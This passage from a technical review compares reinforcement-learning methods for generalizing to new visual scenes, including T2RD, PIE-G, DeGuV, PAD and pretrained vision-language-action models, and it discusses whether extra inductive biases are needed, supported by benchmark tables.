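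Pham and colleagues didn't test DeGuV without its mask, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the mask and how much from the overlaid photographs, color changes, contrastive loss and SVEA's way of training the critic. The lifting score of 227 has a wide spread, with a standard deviation of 135. Pham and colleagues also ran the lifting agent on a real arm without further training, though they had to filter the depth images first because real depth cameras are noisy. They show that the agent's masks picked out the gripper and the cube but report no success rate.

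### Separating content from style

Wang, Lin and colleagues divide the features instead of the pixels. In their method, T2RD, the encoder's output z passes through two branches that produce 100 numbers each. The content features μ should hold what the task needs, and the style features ε should hold the rest. SAC receives only μ. With a prime for the heavily altered copy of an image, the three added losses are

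- ‖μ′ − μ‖², which makes the content the same in both versions;
- ‖z − g(μ′, ε)‖², where a decoder g has to rebuild the plain image's features from the altered copy's content and the plain image's style;
- ‖P(μ′, a) − μ₊‖², where a model P has to predict the next plain image's content, μ₊, from the altered copy and the action.

The second loss discourages μ′ from carrying the altered colors, since these would conflict with the style of the plain image. The third should remove content that doesn't matter for control. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the robot's shadow as an example, but it isn't clear that the loss removes it, because a shadow moves with the body and P can predict it from the pose and the action. They also use bisimulation theory to derive a bound on errors in the Q-values. The bound assumes that distances between content features approximate bisimulation distances, but none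 of the three losses measures bisimulation distances.

The next table averages the scores that Wang, Lin and colleagues list for five Control Suite tasks.

| Agent | Hard colors | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

T2RD has the best score in nine of the fifteen combinations of task and test, but SGQN has a higher average with hard videos. SGQN's lead comes mostly from walking, where it scores 739 and T2RD scores 444, and from catching a ball. This advantage didn't carry over to Pham and colleagues' robot arm, where SGQN kept only 31% of its training return in the hard scenes.

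Much of T2RD's strength comes from how it alters its training images, choosing at random between convolution and overlay. On the finger task with hard videos, it scored 833 with this mixture, 464 with overlay alone and 227 with convolution alone. The same mixture raised SVEA's score from 335 to 650. Separating content from style seems to help further. The individual losses help less consistently. In one of the test scenes for a robot reaching task, T2RD did slightly better without the content-matching loss (27.6) or without the prediction loss (27.7) than with all three losses (25.1).

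T2RD is also designed to discard style, so it fails when a task depends on style. Wang, Lin and colleagues mention navigation that requires recognizing a terrain's texture, which T2RD might discard.

### Encoders trained on photographs

An agent that trains in one room gets little information about how to process images of other rooms, but photographs from the internet contain plenty. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue et al., 2022) replaces DrQ-v2's encoder with part of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The resulting agent, PIE-G, takes the output of the second of the network's four main layers, freezes the weights up to that point, and trains only what comes after them. This approach assumes that the edges and outlines that help to recognize objects in photographs also help to control a robot.

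A frozen encoder's response to a red floor does not depend on what the agent saw in training. The features may still change with the floor, but the encoder has at least processed many colors during pretraining. When Yuan, Xue and colleagues compared two images of a walker in the same pose against different backgrounds, PIE-G's features differed about half as much as SVEA's.

On six Control Suite tasks with hard videos, PIE-G averaged 593 and SVEA 408. PIE-G's lead was large on some tasks (762 against 335 on the finger task) and tiny on others (401 against 393 on swinging up a pole). With easy videos, PIE-G scored lower than SVEA on the pole task (587 against 782).

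The encoder is not the only difference in these comparisons. PIE-G also trains its critic on overlaid photographs, and it was scored after a million environment steps, while Hansen and colleagues trained DrQ and SVEA for 500,000 frames. A robot arm task is a cleaner test because PIE-G trained on it without overlays. Yuan, Xue and colleagues then tested it with the arm, the platform or both recolored.

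| Scene | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 204 | 49 | 199 |
| New arm color | 29 | 21 | 122 |
| New platform color | 1.5 | 24 | 96 |
| Both | 0.8 | 13 | 44 |

DrQ-v2 and PIE-G had almost the same training return, but DrQ-v2 was nearly useless once the platform changed color. PIE-G still lost more than half its return in that scene, so its pretrained features only partly prevented the drop.

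PIE-G also matched or beat DrQ-v2's learning speed and final return on seven of eight tasks. Agents learned less well with a frozen, randomly initialized encoder of the same size, so the benefit comes from ImageNet pretraining rather than the encoder's size.

### Which pretrained features help

PIE-G's performance depends heavily on which encoder layer it uses. On the walking task with hard colors, it scored 840, 884 and 845 with the outputs of the first, second and third layers, but only 306 with the fourth. Later layers of an image classifier describe what an object is, and this information is of little use for determining details such as the angle of a robot's knee. Continuing to train the encoder lowered the walking score with hard videos from 600 to 455 and made learning much slower.

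The source of the images mattered less. With hard videos, an encoder from CLIP, which learned from captioned internet images, scored 615 on walking, and one from MoCo-v2, which learned from unlabeled images, scored 585, so labels are not essential. An encoder trained on first-person videos of daily life scored 441, probably because those videos look so different from a side view of a walker.

PIE-G also relies on batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, but a brighter scene raises the mean to 5. Normalizing with the training statistics would turn a typical value of 5 into 3. PIE-G recomputes the statistics in the test scene, so the 5 becomes 0, as a typical value did in training. Yuan, Xue and colleagues found that this improved returns in the hardest scenes.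 They describe their tests as zero-shot, and no weights change, but recomputing the statistics is a mild form of adaptation. Part of PIE-G's gain may come from the recomputed statistics and not from the pretrained weights.

An ImageNet encoder doesn't always help. Yuan, Xue and colleagues rebuilt RRL, an earlier agent with a pretrained ResNet, on top of DrQ-v2. It scored 46 on the walking task with hard videos, compared with 600 for PIE-G. They attribute the difference to PIE-G's choice of layer and updated statistics.

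In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion about pretraining. They recorded a million steps per dataset on Control Suite and maze tasks, with and without visual distractions, and trained policies to imitate the recorded actions. Some versions first trained an encoder with a separate objective and froze it, and another used DINO, a transformer pretrained on photographs. None of these versions did better overall than training the whole network to imitate from the start.

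| Walker, expert data | Trained end to end | Frozen DINO encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No distractions | 948 | 594 |
| Still backgrounds | 932 | 75 |
| Moving backgrounds | 913 | 33 |

With moving backgrounds, the DINO policy did no better than random actions, which earned about 40. Ortiz and colleagues then trained decoders on the frozen features. The image was fairly easy to recover from DINO's features, but the robot's joint angles and velocities were not.

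The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ortiz and colleagues studied imitation, and their training data already contained the same kind of distractions as the test, so the end-to-end network could learn to ignore them. PIE-G's competitors saw only one scene, so they had no chance to learn this. DINO also expects 224-by-224-pixel images, and Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64-by-64 images to that size, leaving 92% of the input blank. PIE-G's poor results with ResNet's last layer suggest another reason for the difference, which is that features suited to recognition may omit details needed for control. Pretraining on photographs can help an agent generalize, but only if the features preserve the robot's pose.

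### Convolutional and transformer encoders

A vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions than a convolutional network about how parts of an image relate. Hansen and colleagues used one that divides each 96-by-96 image stack into 144 patches. It had about as many parameters as their convolutional encoder, and they trained it from scratch.

On the walking task with hard colors, the transformer lowered DrQ's return from 520 or 569 (the paper gives both figures) to 94, but raised SVEA's from 760 to 877. A more flexible encoder apparently overfits a single scene more easily but can also make better use of altered images.

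SVEA's gain from the transformer didn't carry over to the robot arm. The table gives success rates in new scenes.

| Agent | Encoder | Reach | Follow a moving mark | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Convolutional | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| DrQ | Transformer | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| SVEA | Convolutional | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| SVEA | Transformer | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

Here the convolutional encoder generalized better with both methods. With the transformer, SVEA succeeded more often on pushing during training (0.82 against 0.72 with the convolutional encoder) but far less often in new scenes. These experiments show that an encoder's effect on generalization depends on the training method and the task. They don't explain why convolution helped with new colors, which isn't obvious because its assumptions concern position.

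### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they require beyond the agent's own images and rewards, which affects where people can use them.

| Method | Outside requirement | Training return and speed |
|---|---|---|
| DBC and CRESP | None, but only varied training scenes can teach them to ignore a background | Plain SAC often competes with DBC and its relatives |
| SGQN | Altered images | Below DrQ-v2 on lifting (143 against 242), above it on opening a door (442 against 387) |
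| SAM-G | A pretrained segmentation model | Extra computation in training and in use |
| DeGuV | A depth camera and altered images | Fastest on lifting, about equal to its competitors elsewhere |
| T2RD | Altered images | Faster than SGQN on the Control Suite |
| PIE-G | An encoder pretrained on photographs, and usually altered images | As good as DrQ-v2 or better on seven of eight tasks |
| SVEA with a transformer | Altered images | About as fast as DrQ with the same encoder |

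PIE-G and DeGuV are the clearest cases in which an agent keeps its training speed and return but loses less return in new scenes. Both use information that the training images lack, which PIE-G gets from photographs and DeGuV from a second sensor. Relying on this information also limits both methods. DeGuV's mask depends on distances staying the same, so it could fail if the furniture is moved, and PIE-G's features help only to the extent that they capture what the robot's task requires.

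## Are extra inductive biases necessary?

The methods that generalize better than CURL and DrQ add something to them, such as altered images, pretrained features or a second sensor. Their success suggests that an agent can't become robust to new colors and backgrounds without some such addition. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training data don't determine what an agent does on images it has never seen.
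2. Something other than the data must therefore determine which of the many matching policies training produces.
3. The defaults of CURL and DrQ (convolution, small crops or shifts, and fitting rewards) don't favor policies that ignore color and background.
4. Robustness to new colors and backgrounds therefore requires a further assumption or further information.

### What logic can establish

Steps 1 and 2 follow from logic alone. Two policies that act identically on every training image earn the same training return, and training has to end with a single policy. Something must decide between them, but it need not be a sensible preference. In the earlier arrow example, the starting weights determined which policy training produced.

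A variation on that example shows why every agent has to rely on something besides its data. The correct action x is again −1 or +1 with equal probability, and in training an arrow on a gray floor points left for −1 and right for +1. Two possible worlds differ only when the floor is red. The arrow still points left for −1 and right for +1 in the ordinary world, but in the mirrored world the renderer flips every image with a red floor, so the arrow's directions are reversed. The change to a red floor is a visual shift in both worlds, because the reward for each action stays the same.

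Let p be the probability that the agent chooses +1 when it sees a right arrow on red, and q the probability that it chooses +1 when it sees a left arrow on red. Its success rates are

ordinary world: ½p + ½(1 − q),

mirrored world: ½(1 − p) + ½q.

These add up to 1 whatever p and q are, so every policy averages 50% across the two worlds. The training data are identical in both, so any preference for the ordinary world has to come from something other than the data.

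Kirk and colleagues suspect that something like the no-free-lunch theorem applies to zero-shot generalization, so that improving it in some settings could harm it in others. They don't prove this, but they note that it is easy to design environments where generalization is impossible without strong knowledge of the test conditions. They also expect some tests to be harder than others. An agent trained in dim and bright rooms may cope with a brightness in between, but there is no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle a kind of change absent from training.

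This reasoning shows that an agent needs some assumption, but not that it needs an extra one. A convolutional network that has learned to recognize arrows on gray might already recognize them on red. Step 3 is therefore an empirical claim. The losses of CURL and DrQ never compare two colors, so they do not determine how the agent responds to a new one. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, DrQ kept 58% of its walking return in strongly recolored scenes, so its defaults provided some robustness, though far from enough.

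Step 4 follows from the others if it concerns reliable robustness. A lucky random seed could still produce a robust agent without any addition.

### When similar environments are enough

In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) analyze mathematically whether an agent will generalize efficiently if its environments are sufficiently alike. They consider a family of environments with the same states and actions, in which returns lie between 0 and 1. The agent can train in several of these environments and aims for a high average return over the whole family.

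Their first condition, Weak Proximity, limits how much rewards and transition probabilities can differ between environments. It also requires a single policy that is nearly optimal in every environment from the usual starting state. This sounds like a generous condition, but Malik and colleagues prove that it isn't sufficient. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, |A| the number of actions, and d the number of features that describe a state and action. In the worst case, an agent needs on the order of

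min(|A|^H, 2^d)

queries to find a policy within 0.25 of the best simple one, even with a success probability of only one half. With two actions, 50 steps and enough features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries. The result holds even if the agent can solve each environment separately with little effort and can try any action in any state it likes. The proof uses a branching tree of possible action sequences. Small differences in reward hide the one sequence that works everywhere, so the agent may have to try nearly all of them.

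Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just the starting one. If transitions are also deterministic and the same in every environment, an agent can build a good policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples a number of environments roughly proportional to H², estimates the value of each action in them, and picks the action with the best average. The total sampling required is then polynomial instead of exponential.

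The two conditions look very different for a visual shift because changing the renderer leaves rewards and transitions alone. A policy that is optimal for the latent states in one scene is therefore optimal in every scene, from every state. If the agent could see the latent state directly, including joint angles, it would have nothing left to generalize. The difficulty lies entirely in inferring latent states from images, but Malik and colleagues let their agent see the state. Their exponential bound also depends on differences in rewards or transitions, which a visual shift doesn't produce. Their theorem therefore can't establish step 4 for visual shifts.

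It does show that a loose notion of similarity can be misleading, and that the kind of structure the environments share matters more. Malik and colleagues note that traffic signs look different from country to country, but that a driving agent could use their method if it already had a mapping from each sign's image to its meaning. Such a mapping is rarely available in advance, and they leave open how to learn one efficiently.

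### Training in varied scenes

The strongest objection to the argument is that an agent may need only more varied training images. KAGE-Bench tests this directly, using the same plain PPO agent each time and changing only the background. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs.

| Training background | Test background | Success, training | Success, test | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
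| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| One photograph | Another photograph | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Three photographs | Another photograph | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |
| Three photographs, skeleton as player | Another photograph | 0.97 | 0.98 | −1.0% |

Using three photographs in training eliminates the gap without a new loss, a new architecture or any augmentation. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that more visual diversity in training reduces the gap. Even one photograph helps greatly compared with a black screen, probably because it contains many colors and textures.

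Variety may matter less than the table suggests, because black is an unusual starting point. If the network receives black pixels as zeros, they contribute nothing to the gradient of the filter weights that multiply them, so they do little to train those weights. Cherepanov and colleagues didn't train on a single bright color, which would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of avoiding black. The new photograph also came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result doesn't show that training on three photographs would help an agent handle other changes, such as a change in lighting.

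Larger experiments show that agents can need a lot of variety in training to generalize. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games and trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each. Agents strongly overfit the small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Past a certain point, adding levels raised the training score in many games, so variety doesn't always slow learning. Larger networks also learned faster and generalized better. An agent might need fewer scenes if only the colors changed and the layouts stayed the same. However, the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, which makes the test easier than a move from black to purple.

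Domain randomization adds visual variety by redrawing the simulated scene with random colors or textures during training. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, tried this with SAC on nine Control Suite tasks. They trained the agent on 100 color schemes from the test distribution but with less variation, because training on the full distribution didn't converge. In recolored scenes, randomization raised the walking return from 414 to 594, but the agent did worse than plain SAC on five of the nine tasks. On spinning an object with a robot finger, the return fell from 626 to 465. With video backgrounds, the randomized agent did worse on five of eight tasks.

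These failures probably occur because random colors lack the textures and movement of videos, and because highly varied images are harder to learn from, which is the problem SODA addresses.

### Whether choosing the data is a bias

Defenders of the argument can reply that someone had to choose the three photographs. Hansen and Wang state that domain randomization assumes the randomized scenes cover the changes the agent will meet in the test. A designer who randomizes colors but not lighting is therefore assuming that the lighting will not change.

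This reply is correct, but it can make the claim about inductive biases untestable. Someone chooses the training data in every experiment, so if that choice counts as an inductive bias, no result could show that an agent generalized without one. The claim would also be no help in deciding how to build a learner.

A narrower definition avoids this by counting only what lies outside the training data as an inductive bias. Under this definition, images from a recolored simulator are data. The simulator computes the next state and the reward, so if a task depends on color, the agent can learn that from the reward. Random convolution alters images without this check. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers can view augmentation either as extra data or as a way of enforcing an invariance. The second view is more informative when the right action for an altered image is assumed without being checked.

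On the narrower definition, the agent trained on three photographs is a counterexample to the claim that a learner always needs an extra inductive bias. It isn't a counterexample to step 4, which also allows for further information. The training data alone weren't enough, however. Logically, training on red, green and blue backgrounds determines the response to purple no more than training on a black background does. The network also needed its existing inductive biases to generalize from three colors to a fourth, which it did fairly well.

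This shows that step 3 is ambiguous, because whether an agent's defaults favor robustness depends on the training data. The same convolutional network failed on purple after training on black but handled new photographs after training on three others. Step 3 is much better supported for agents trained in one scene with fixed colors, as CURL and DrQ usually are, than for convolutional agents in general.

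### Large pretrained policies

Recent vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, might also avoid the need for extra inductive biases. Most start with a network pretrained on large collections of images and text, then learn from robot demonstrations. If pretraining made them robust to new scenes, nobody would have to specify which visual changes to ignore.

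Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on simulated manipulation tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for six of them.

| Model | Original scene | New lighting | New background | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 4.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
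| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 58.3 |

Pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. OpenVLA almost never succeeded under new lighting, and most models failed badly when the camera moved. UniVLA and π0 had nearly the same success rate in the original scene but differed by 20 points under new lighting, so the original score is a poor predictor of robustness here too.

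The better models performed well with new backgrounds, but some of this robustness may not reflect an understanding of the scene. Success dropped sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target objects, and they conclude that the models had partly memorized positions. A new background would have little effect on a robot that reaches toward a memorized position. The models still used their cameras, since success fell to nearly zero when every image was black.

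An additional camera explains some of the robustness. With a camera on the robot's wrist, OpenVLA-OFT scored 17.6 points higher under new lighting and 42.9 points higher when the main camera moved, but no higher with new backgrounds. With only the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time. Like DeGuV's depth camera, the wrist camera provides information from a second sensor.

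Newer models do considerably better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that succeeds in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tests overall and 94.1% of those with new backgrounds, compared with 98.2% in the original scenes. π0.5 and X-VLA do even better on new backgrounds. The ΔWAM model doesn't use the large-scale robot pretraining that several competing models do, but its training gives extra weight to prediction errors that matter for the robot's actions, which is an inductive bias. Changes of viewpoint remain a weakness.

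These models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, so their results are weak evidence of how reinforcement learning affects a pretrained network. RIPT-VLA, whose training includes reinforcement learning, scored within about two points of OpenVLA-OFT in every column. That is mildly encouraging, because further reward-based training could have made the model specialize in its training scenes. But one model isn't enough to show whether pretrained robustness generally survives such training.

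Pretraining therefore weakens the case for hand-designed invariances but doesn't refute step 4. Like PIE-G's encoder, a pretrained policy was trained on many images from outside the training scene. The designer no longer has to list the changes that don't matter, but the pretraining data still have to contain enough relevant variety.

### Learning from the new scene

An agent could also adapt after it reaches the new scene, as it does in PAD, which Hansen, Jangir and colleagues introduced. PAD isn't zero-shot, but it needs neither a reward in the new scene nor a forecast of how the scene will change.

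During training, PAD's encoder φ serves both the policy and a second network g. On the Control Suite, g looks at the features of two consecutive observations and predicts the action the agent took between them. The loss is

‖aₜ − g(φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊₁))‖².

The agent has a record of its actions, so it can compute this loss without a reward. During the test, it makes one gradient update to φ and g after each step and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. If a new background has changed the features so that g can no longer identify the action, the updates should partly correct them. However, they are not guaranteed to restore the features the policy uses, since several different encoders could allow g to identify the action.

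The gains are consistent but mostly small. In recolored scenes, adaptation improved the return on all nine tasks. Walking rose from 406 to 468, and catching a ball in a cup rose from 471 to 563. With easy video backgrounds, walking rose from 694 to 717. Adaptation helped more when the agent spent longer in the new scene. In episodes ten times as long, it raised the walking return in recolored scenes by 44%, from 3,830 to 5,505. On a real robot arm trained only in simulation, adaptation raised the success rate for pushing a cube across a patterned tablecloth from 64% to 88%, though the cloth also increased friction. PAD still performs poorly under severe visual changes. With hard video backgrounds, Hansen and Wang report a walking return of 93 for PAD, less than a quarter of SODA's.

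PAD also makes assumptions, because the designer must choose what the agent predicts. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues compared two choices in a three-dimensional maze with new textures or lighting. One version predicted actions, as on the Control Suite. The other rotated each image by a multiple of 90 degrees and predicted the rotation. The table gives average returns with and without adaptation.

| What changed | Actions, fixed | Actions, adapting | Rotation, fixed | Rotation, adapting |
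|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| Floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lighting | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

In every scene, predicting rotations helped the agent and predicting actions made it worse. The returns vary a lot between runs, but a drop of about 700 points with new lighting is too large to dismiss. On the Control Suite, however, action prediction was more reliable than rotation prediction. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues suggest that predicting actions suits motor control and predicting rotations suits tasks that require understanding the scene. They acknowledge that PAD relies on prior knowledge to choose between them. Adaptation thus replaces an assumption about which visual changes will occur with one about which prediction task will keep the features useful.

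### When an added bias does harm

An assumption that helps on one task can make another impossible to learn. This may be why CURL and DrQ never learned KAGE-Bench's game. SVEA and a version of PPO trained on randomly cropped and resized images also failed, and all four had a training success rate of only about 0.01. The version of PPO trained with patches of solid color over its images did learn the game.

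Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that cropping and shifting caused the failures, because a player needs exact screen positions to judge the distance to a cliff and time a jump. The two augmented versions of PPO are the best evidence for this, since they use the same algorithm and only the one that disturbed positions failed. The explanation is less convincing for DrQ, because a small shift moves the player and the cliff together, so the pixel distance between them stays the same, whereas resizing changes it. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also differ from PPO in their learning algorithms and ran in separate code, and either difference could have contributed to their failure.

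Ignoring color can be just as harmful. Kirk and colleagues recommend removing color from the image if it will change in the test and is irrelevant to the task, and both conditions matter. Imagine a robot that has to press the red one of two buttons, with the other blue and their positions random. If the robot responds identically when the two colors trade places, it presses the left button with the same probability p in both arrangements. Its success rate is then

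½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

so it can do no better than chance. Hansen and Wang's pushing task also marks its goal with color, a red disc, and random convolution ruined SAC's training there. They don't attribute that failure to the loss of color, though, and the disc's shape might have been enough to identify it.

The robot with the two buttons fails during training, so the designer could tell from its low return that the invariance is too broad. Training return does not reveal that an agent lacks a useful invariance. An invariance that is too broad can also go unnoticed. If the red button is always on the left during training, a robot that ignores color can succeed every time by pressing the left button, and it will fail only when someone swaps the buttons.
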